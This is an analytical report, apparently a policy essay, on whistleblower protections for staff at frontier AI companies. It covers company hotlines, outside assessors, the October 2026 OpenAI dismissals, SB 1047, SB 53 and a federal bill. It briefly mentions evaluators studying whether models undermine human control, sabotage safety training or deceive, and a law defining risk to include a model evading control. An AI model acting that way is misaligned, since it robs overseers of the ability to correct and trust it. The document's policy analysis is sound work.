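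In August an OpenAI spokesperson said that Saunders and Kokotajlo had mischaracterised the company's position on SB 1047. OpenAI had argued for federal rules, but the two men were right that it opposed this bill. The spokesperson's complaint did not rebut their charges about GPT-4 in India or the security breach. The September statement contained no accusations, and none of the four companies is known to have replied to it.

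OpenAI also gave assurances to five senators who had asked about its contracts and safety work. Kwon replied in writing at the end of July 2024, and Altman set out the main commitments in a public post on 1 August. He said OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety across the whole company and was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. He also repeated that the company had voided its non-disparagement terms in May.

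OpenAI had first promised the 20% figure in July 2023, before the senators' letter, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Counting safety work across the whole company made the promise easier to keep, since routine work on products could qualify. The assurance about contracts was more credible because former employees could check it against their own emails.

### Why the 2026 statement was easier to endorse

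OpenAI endorsed the letter in July 2026, saying that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic also supported the letter, which it called a petition, and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. thezvi reproduced both endorsements. ABC7 reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, had both signed, so the companies' silence did not necessarily mean disapproval.

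Endorsement required little of the companies. The signers accused no company of wrongdoing and blamed the danger on "intense competitive pressure", which every company can say it faces. They addressed their request to the US government, so an endorsing company did not have to change a contract, admit an auditor or delay a product. They also asked only for the tools to slow down later. As thezvi noted, people could sign without believing it was time to use those tools, and their employers could endorse the request on the same basis. If governments did impose a slower pace, it would presumably hold back each company's rivals as well.

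OpenAI would have given up much more by accepting the 2024 texts than by accepting the 2026 statement. Under the Right to Warn demands, it would have lost the power to punish some people who published its secrets, and under SB 1047 it would have faced audits and fines. John Schulman, commenting on the 2026 statement, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved, which suggests what a more demanding version might have included.

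The endorsements still had some value. Anthropic told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow it", which is plainer than anything in the statement. Altman said on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If either company later lobbies against such tools, critics can quote these remarks.

### The four demands in practice

The table compares the Right to Warn demands with what each company is publicly known to do. The information on Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies dates from November 2025 to January 2026.

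| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism | Largely met: dropped its standard terms in May 2024 | Largely met: began dropping its terms in June 2024 and does not enforce old ones | Partly met: some public assurance about safety whistleblowing | No public assurance |
| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met: an anonymous line to Compliance, which may inform a board committee | Partly met: an anonymous line to an executive, for breaches of the scaling policy | Unclear: full policy not public | Unclear: full policy not public |
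| Open criticism, with an exception for trade secrets | Partly met: staff publish opinions, but leaking confidential information is misconduct | Partly met: staff have publicly criticised the company's plans | Unclear | Unclear |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes fail | Not met, except where EU law requires it | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment |
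| Published whistleblowing policy (not one of the four demands) | Full policy, October 2024, revised January 2026 | Partial policy, December 2025 | None | None |

The companies conceded the most on non-disparagement agreements, where they had the least to lose. Those agreements had become an embarrassment by June 2024, and a company that drops them can still protect its secrets with confidentiality agreements. OpenAI (2026) said in a summary of its whistleblowing policy that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited national security as a reason.

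### Who answers the hotline

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, saying it had long had one. The AI safety entry in that version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An employee who thought a model was dangerous but knew of no broken rule faced much the same problem that Lessig had identified in whistleblower law.

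OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) partly fixes this. It adds a category called "AI Safety Concerns", which includes new risks from a model's capabilities and inadequate safeguards, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Employees can report these concerns orally or in writing through the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, and its staff can ask the caller follow-up questions through the same system.

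Safety concerns raised through OpenAI's hotline go to the Compliance team, which consults people who know the subject. Compliance may conclude that the right people have already considered the issue, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. A concern reaches the board only if somebody inside the company sends it there, whereas Saunders had wanted the board and outsiders to receive each concern at the same time. Employees may go to regulators, Congress or other authorities without telling OpenAI, and the company promises in its policy not to punish them for it. The policy does not name an independent organisation to receive concerns.

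OpenAI also has a weaker procedure for safety concerns than for reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over, and it says the review is not a formal investigation. Suppose an employee learns that OpenAI will release a model in two weeks although it did badly in a test for biological risks. If managers have deliberately broken the company's testing policy, she can report misconduct and expect an update within a month. If they have followed the policy and she thinks it is inadequate, she has no deadline. In either case, OpenAI could release the model before she learns the outcome.

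The policy's main text covers people who work for OpenAI, including contractors and interns. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. Seven of the 13 Right to Warn signers had already left OpenAI, so a policy like this would generally not have covered them, though their letter asked for a channel for both current and former employees.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company its criticisms, although OpenAI said it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of 13 recommendations, including three of the five most important. The policy still had no appeals process, no guarantee that the promise against retaliation was legally enforceable and no plan to report on how well the system worked.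 AIWI nevertheless called it the most comprehensive policy any frontier AI company had published.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its responsible scaling policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder. Reports about Kaplan go to the president. An employee who thinks the company's leaders are too relaxed about risk would therefore be reporting that concern to one of them.

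Anthropic promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows its whistleblowing policy, which AIWI said no other frontier AI company had done. AIWI also credited Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems slightly generous, since SB 53, which requires large AI developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, was due to take effect two weeks later. But Anthropic had already said it planned to publish more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and it did so within about a month.

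Google and Meta are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7 and Meta 2.2. Google's lead over OpenAI probably means nothing, and the scores predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest published policies. Google scored well for the range of people it protected and for explaining how to report to outside authorities, but badly for the policy's accessibility. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands put Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

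A good policy won't help employees who are afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Employees have some reason for caution, because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is, since about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also started internally. Still, reporting internally makes the company aware of the complaint, which can expose the employee to retaliation.

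### Opinions and secrets

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can evidently say alarming things about AI in public and keep their jobs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the world was "locked in a deadly race", and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon that September. In 2024, the four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously.

The signers had also asked for freedom to reveal confidential information that was not a trade secret, but OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The policy makes no exception for information that would be useless to a competitor, such as a manager's remark that a safety test doesn't matter.

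The EU appendix comes much closer to what the signers wanted. Under EU law, a person who goes public may have protection if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The second condition is an exception for emergencies, which the Right to Warn letter lacked. An OpenAI employee in Dublin may therefore have more freedom to warn the public than a colleague in San Francisco, though only about possible breaches of EU law. OpenAI included these terms because the law required them, and other companies with enough staff in the EU have the same obligations.

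The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for a narrower whistleblower clause in SB 1047, which is consistent with that report. Companies have a reason to prefer voluntary policies to laws, because they can revise their own policies whenever they like.

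### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI put its promises to a hard test when it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

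*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model and said colleagues were now afraid to speak.

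Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email, using permissions the company had granted for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. That reason differs from Korbak's and counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing people for talking to METR. But OpenAI has refused to give details, so its own account is just as hard to check.

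The case also shows a gap in OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. OpenAI promises that employees are "always free" to report to an outside authority, but it defines outside authorities as government bodies. METR is not a government body, so an employee who tells METR's auditors too much can't rely on that clause, even if OpenAI invited the auditors in.

### Outside assessors

The Right to Warn signers wanted an independent organisation with relevant expertise to receive employees' concerns. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside experts unusual access to their work, which partly met that demand.

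On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators could study the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they were assessing.

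Saunders had imagined something similar in 2024, and METR soon showed how it could work in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers.

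Readers therefore have to take much on trust, but they are better off than readers of the employee letters. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, whereas a signer bound by a confidentiality agreement could usually say only that such evidence existed.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control or the training meant to make them safe. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. According to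 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

Altman pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge. He thought OpenAI had plausibly met the looser commitment to outside evaluation that companies made in an accord with the White House. The three dismissed employees had warned in October that OpenAI might use their case to justify giving auditors less access. The pilot's limits are consistent with that fear, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for them, such as security.

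Assessors can find problems that employees haven't reported or are afraid to report, but they are a poor substitute for the anonymous channel the signers wanted. They study the questions in their agreements, so an employee worried about something else may have nobody to tell. Talking to an assessor in the office is also less anonymous than calling a hotline. OpenAI's terms include a protocol for discussions between assessors and employees. Clear rules like these might have prevented the argument between Korbak and OpenAI about what he was allowed to tell METR.

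## How California and Congress responded

AI companies can change their whistleblowing policies at any time, so employees are safer when the law protects them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some safety staff at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Its protection is narrower than that in an earlier bill, SB 1047, whose whistleblower clause legislators widened after the Right to Warn letter. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill. Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI several times in 2024 and introduced a federal whistleblower bill in 2025, but the bill had apparently not become law by late 2026.

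### The whistleblower clause before and after the letter

Under the whistleblower clause in the 16 April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general that it was breaking the bill's safety rules, or punish them for doing so. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest. The Right to Warn signers asked for an anonymous channel seven weeks later, so they can't have inspired this part of the bill.

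The April clause would have done little to close the gap Lessig described, because it protected reports to the state only if they concerned a breach of the bill. An employee who saw a danger the bill's rules did not cover would still have had no violation to report.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June, two weeks after the letter. Its staff opened their analysis with three paragraphs from the letter, but wrongly dated the letter 2 June and described all the signers as OpenAI employees, when two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that the bill would strengthen the "weak obligations" the signers had criticized, and repeated the letter's phrase about human extinction when praising the committee's own amendments. Those amendments did not widen the whistleblower clause, but Wiener promised to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to widen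 it.

| | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities | The same people, plus subcontractors who did such work |
| What they could report to the state | The developer was breaking the bill's safety rules | The same, or an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| To whom | The attorney general | The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner |
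| Who could not silence or punish them | The developer | The developer and its contractors, including through terms of employment |
| What the internal channel was for | Breaches of the safety rules and misleading statements about the safety protocol | The same, plus breaches of any other law and failures to tell employees about known risks |

The most important change was that employees could report a dangerous model "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". An employee who learned that an unreleased model could guide a novice in growing a dangerous virus could have gone straight to the attorney general under the August text, without first having to find a broken rule, as the April text required.

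The protection also covered risks from models too small for the bill's testing rules, as long as the employer had trained another model that was large enough. National Law Review later described the protection more narrowly, as covering risks from "the covered model". The bill's opening summary uses the same words, but the clause itself is broader.

Neither version protected an employee who went to a newspaper, but the attorney general could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest. The August text required officials to remove confidential and dangerous details first. Saunders had wanted an outside body that could warn the public without releasing the underlying documents, and this clause would have let the attorney general do that.

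The Markup reported that legislators had widened the clause on the privacy committee's recommendation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She also argued that protection should extend beyond known risks, because AI systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about the bill but said little about whistleblowers. The exception was Anthropic, which asked for a narrower clause.

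In the article The Markup published, Kokotajlo told the news organisation CalMatters that if SB 1047 had been in effect in 2022, it would have prevented the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India or led an employee to report it promptly. He was probably too optimistic. The bill applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the privacy committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that, so the bill probably would not have covered OpenAI in 2022. His case would have been stronger if it had, because the bill required developers to follow their own safety protocols and protected employees who reported a breach, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

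### The votes and the veto

The California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes the next day.

Some of the most prominent opposition came from Newsom's own party in Washington. In mid-August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to him urging a veto if the bill reached his desk. They thought it focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting existing harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. They also objected that companies would have to follow safety standards that federal scientists were still developing. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill a day later.

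The members of Congress were right that the catastrophes were hypothetical. The former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo agreed that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet, but they wanted rules in place before such systems arrived, so this objection did not answer their argument. The objection that standards were unfinished was stronger, because a company could hardly know in 2024 which tests a court would later consider adequate.

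Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In a message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length a year later, he gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It took no account of how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it imposed strict standards on even basic functions.
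- It was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and how their capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument that regulation should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's reasons for the veto barely addressed the employees' arguments. The September signers had called testing for severe harms feasible and appropriate. Newsom did not dispute that it was feasible, but he thought the bill applied it to the wrong models. Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued that voluntary promises were not enough, and he seemed to agree, since he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". He vetoed the whistleblower clause along with the rest of the bill but did not mention whistleblowers.

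The veto is also hard to reconcile with his demand for evidence. The Right to Warn signers had complained that the companies held much of the evidence about AI risk and that staff could not share it. A law that let employees take test results to the attorney general would have given the state some of the evidence he said it lacked.

### The governor's expert report

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to study how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had opposed SB 1047, so the group's conclusions were harder to dismiss as those of the bill's supporters. In its June 2025 report, the group agreed with the Right to Warn signers' central factual claim, writing that frontier AI companies "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The group also compared the danger of secrecy with the tobacco industry's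 concealment of what it knew about smoking.

The working group also described the same gap in whistleblower law, pointing out that a company could create a clear risk without breaking any law if it released a model without following its own safety policy. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

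The working group's example closely resembles the India test, which Kokotajlo had made public a year earlier. This is only weak evidence of influence, because skipping a safety procedure is an obvious example to choose.

### How SB 53 became law

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, before the report came out. In its April 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee described just two measures in the bill, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. Whistleblower protection had been only a small part of SB 1047, the bill that SB 53 replaced.

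The bill's sponsors argued that AI researchers and engineers "will likely be the first to know" about a serious danger, and that company contracts might stop them from reporting it. They added that in a more established industry, a safety hazard would probably break an existing rule, so the law would already protect whoever reported it. Committee staff thought whistleblowers were especially important in AI because most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate models without help from insiders.

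Nobody registered opposition to SB 53 in time for the April hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). After the expert report, Wiener added requirements that the companies publish information about their safety work, and business groups began to object. The Assembly approved the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

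By then, legislators had narrowed the whistleblower clause. According to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version still covered contractors, and an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. It also barred companies from using contracts to silence outside organisations that assessed their risks. In early September, legislators removed contractors and added a stricter test for what a protected report had to reveal. The privacy committee attributed the bill's overall narrowing to opponents' concerns.

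The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected to the clause. They said California already had strong whistleblower laws, which were deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone knew what they covered. But the Right to Warn signers had complained about exactly that limit to illegal acts. The groups had a better argument about the new test, which was that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so a company and an employee could read the same words differently. That uncertainty is at least as bad for the employee, who has to decide whether to risk a career on how a judge later interprets those words.

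### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. An employee has to meet three conditions to use the law's whistleblower protection.

The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A biosecurity tester at OpenAI would presumably be covered, a recruiter or salesperson would not, and many engineers might be unsure whether they are.

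To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has violated another part of the law, for example by publishing a false statement about its safety work. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

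The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), also bars companies from using contracts to prevent these reports. It does not list journalists or independent organisations as recipients. A "federal authority" presumably includes an agency, but it is less clear whether it includes a member of Congress.

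The virus report from the earlier example would probably pass the subject-matter test, because the employee would have a specific danger, a document to support it and a release date two weeks away. A report based only on a feeling that the company was moving too fast would probably fail, as would reports from most signers of the 2024 letters if they contained only what the letters said.

Contractors are the most important omission. The privacy committee's staff noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who try to break a model's safeguards, would have no protection. The METR staff who received employee-like access to Anthropic in October 2026 are in this position because they are not its employees. Former employees do not seem to be covered either. They may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public can, but the whistleblower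 clause would not protect them from a lawsuit for doing so.

SB 53 created new legal duties, and California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of law to the government or a superior. San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it called SB 53's whistleblower protections an illusion. The general law applies to all industries but covers only employees and only violations of law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. A salesperson who learned that OpenAI was ignoring its published safety framework could probably use the general law, even though SB 53's own clause does not cover her. She would have no protection if the company followed the framework but the framework itself was dangerously weak.

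### The anonymous channel and reports to the state

SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, much like the one in SB 1047. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused.

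The law requires more for the gravest safety concerns than OpenAI's policy does for ordinary ones, where the person who raises a concern is promised only that they will hear when the review is over. It also sends the gravest concerns to the board without waiting for the compliance team's approval. But these reports are quarterly, so directors might not see a dangerous test result reported in the first week of January until the end of March, which could be too late if the company is about to release a model. The channel also stays inside the company, whereas the Right to Warn signers wanted one that reached regulators and an independent organisation.

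Another part of SB 53 more directly addresses the letter's complaint that companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover unreleased models. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so civil society, which the letter also mentioned, has to rely on the safety frameworks and risk summaries that companies must publish.

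The public can't yet tell how often employees have used the whistleblower clause. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and remove names, and the privacy committee's staff expected it not to identify the companies. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have published an individual complaint.

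In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, Tomek Korbak said the company fired him over what he told METR. If so, the clause would not have helped much. It would not protect an employee who warned METR's auditors about a danger, because METR is neither a federal authority nor part of OpenAI.

### Would SB 53 have protected a report about India?

In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo alleged that GPT-4 had reached users in India in breach of OpenAI's safety procedures. Suppose SB 53 had already been in force and an OpenAI employee had wanted to report the test while it was running.

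GPT-4 was probably too small to bring OpenAI under the law, so the law would not have protected the employee on the facts of 2022. OpenAI's current models are presumably large enough, so the law would apply to the company if the same thing happened with one of them.

1. The employee would need the right job. Someone who prepared cases for the safety board would probably qualify. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, might have had to argue about it.
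2. She would probably fail to show a catastrophic danger. The chatbot in India insulted and threatened people, but Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee who testified about the episode, did not think it had posed a huge risk.
3. She might succeed by reporting a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. If OpenAI's framework stated that no model would reach users without the board's approval, and OpenAI let a partner skip that step, she could report a breach of the law. If the rule existed only in an internal document, she could not.
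4. She would have to report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right person at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, and SB 53 would not have protected that.

Microsoft's part in the test would complicate the third step, because OpenAI could argue that it had kept its own promise and that Microsoft had broken the rules of a joint board. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was in violation, but she would want a lawyer.

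How much employees can report therefore depends largely on how much their company has chosen to promise in public. A detailed framework gives them more violations to report than a vague one. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for that review.

The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner would be a closer case under SB 53. He said OpenAI had punished him for sending the board a memo about weak security. The law requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased models from theft. If Aschenbrenner had reasonable cause to think OpenAI was not following its framework, the memo might be a protected report, since directors would probably count as people with authority over him. OpenAI also accused him of leaking a document to outside researchers, which the law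 would not protect.

The April 2025 version of SB 53 set a burden of proof for cases like this one, where the employer gives a different reason for punishing an employee. The employee had to show only that a protected report had probably contributed to the punishment. The company then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its account of the leak in detail, which it has never done in public.

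### Congress's letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress questioned OpenAI three times within three weeks in the summer of 2024. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of staff. They asked whether OpenAI would drop any other terms that could penalise critics, including its power to exclude people from equity sales. OpenAI's promise in May not to cancel anyone's equity had left that power in place. The senators also asked whether the government could test the company's next major model before release.

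Grassley's letter of 1 August focused on the non-disclosure agreements and the complaint to the SEC. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. They were the most explicit about the employees' role, citing the Right to Warn letter and repeating the charge about India.

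The letters drew answers, including Altman's renewed promise on computing power for safety and his assurance about contracts. But a senator's letter does not oblige a company to keep such promises, and all three letters were about OpenAI, so employees at Google DeepMind or Meta gained nothing from them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley tried to create a general rule in May 2025, when he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced it in the House. Grassley linked the bill to AI companies' restrictive agreements, which he had asked Altman about the previous summer.

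The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior at work. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. An employee who won could get the job back and twice the lost pay. Employers could not make staff waive these rights or force them into private arbitration, which OpenAI's 2023 exit agreement had required.

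The bill is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, it is not limited to staff with safety jobs, and the danger does not have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property. Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage would fit the category of security weaknesses almost exactly. But the bill does not protect disclosures to the public, so it would not meet the Right to Warn signers' demand to protect employees who publish confidential information after other channels fail.

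The bill had apparently not passed by late 2026. In October of that year, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI fired its safety researchers, a request they probably would not have needed to make if federal law already required such protection. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

The 2026 statement asked the federal government for something much larger, an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. By November 2026, AI companies had made commitments on outside evaluation in an accord with the White House. Outside evaluators could help verify a slowdown at those companies, but an accord between American companies and their own government provides no way to check what a laboratory in China is doing.

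### How much the letters changed

A law passed after a letter was not necessarily passed because of it. The employees' influence is clearest where officials quoted them or filled a gap they had described, and weakest where a measure was already under way.

| Response | Connection with the employees' letters | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel in SB 1047 | None, since it was in the bill in April 2024 | Wiener's talks with people in the technology industry from autumn 2023 |
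| Wider whistleblower clause in SB 1047 | Strong: the committee that recommended it quoted the Right to Warn letter, and the new clause covered unregulated dangers | Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements, and other complaints from insiders |
| Warren and Trahan's letter | Direct: they cited the Right to Warn letter | Press reports about OpenAI |
| Whistleblower clause in SB 53 | Indirect: it grew out of SB 1047, and its sponsors made a similar argument | The governor's expert report |
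| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Indirect, through the dispute over OpenAI's contracts | The SEC complaint and Grassley's long record of supporting whistleblowers |

The wider clause in SB 1047 is the best evidence that a letter changed a bill. The timing fits, and the new clause removed a limit the signers had complained about, that existing protections "focus on illegal activity." But Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements more than two weeks before the letter, and Bauer-Kahan's explanation also applies to that story. The signers gave legislators a specific defect to fix, though legislators might have widened the clause without the letter.

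The connection weakens after the veto. Neither the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 nor the Assembly privacy committee that September mentioned the Right to Warn letter in its analysis of SB 53. The privacy committee did cite the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and Kokotajlo's later forecast of AGI. SB 53's sponsors said that researchers would be "the first to know" about a danger, which is nearly the wording of the August letter. Two of the three sponsors had backed SB 1047, whose campaign published that letter on its website, so they may well have taken the argument from it.

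Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, also registered its support for SB 53. So did Anthropic, which had asked for a much narrower whistleblower clause a year earlier. The September 2024 statement seems to have achieved the least, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without responding to the signatories.
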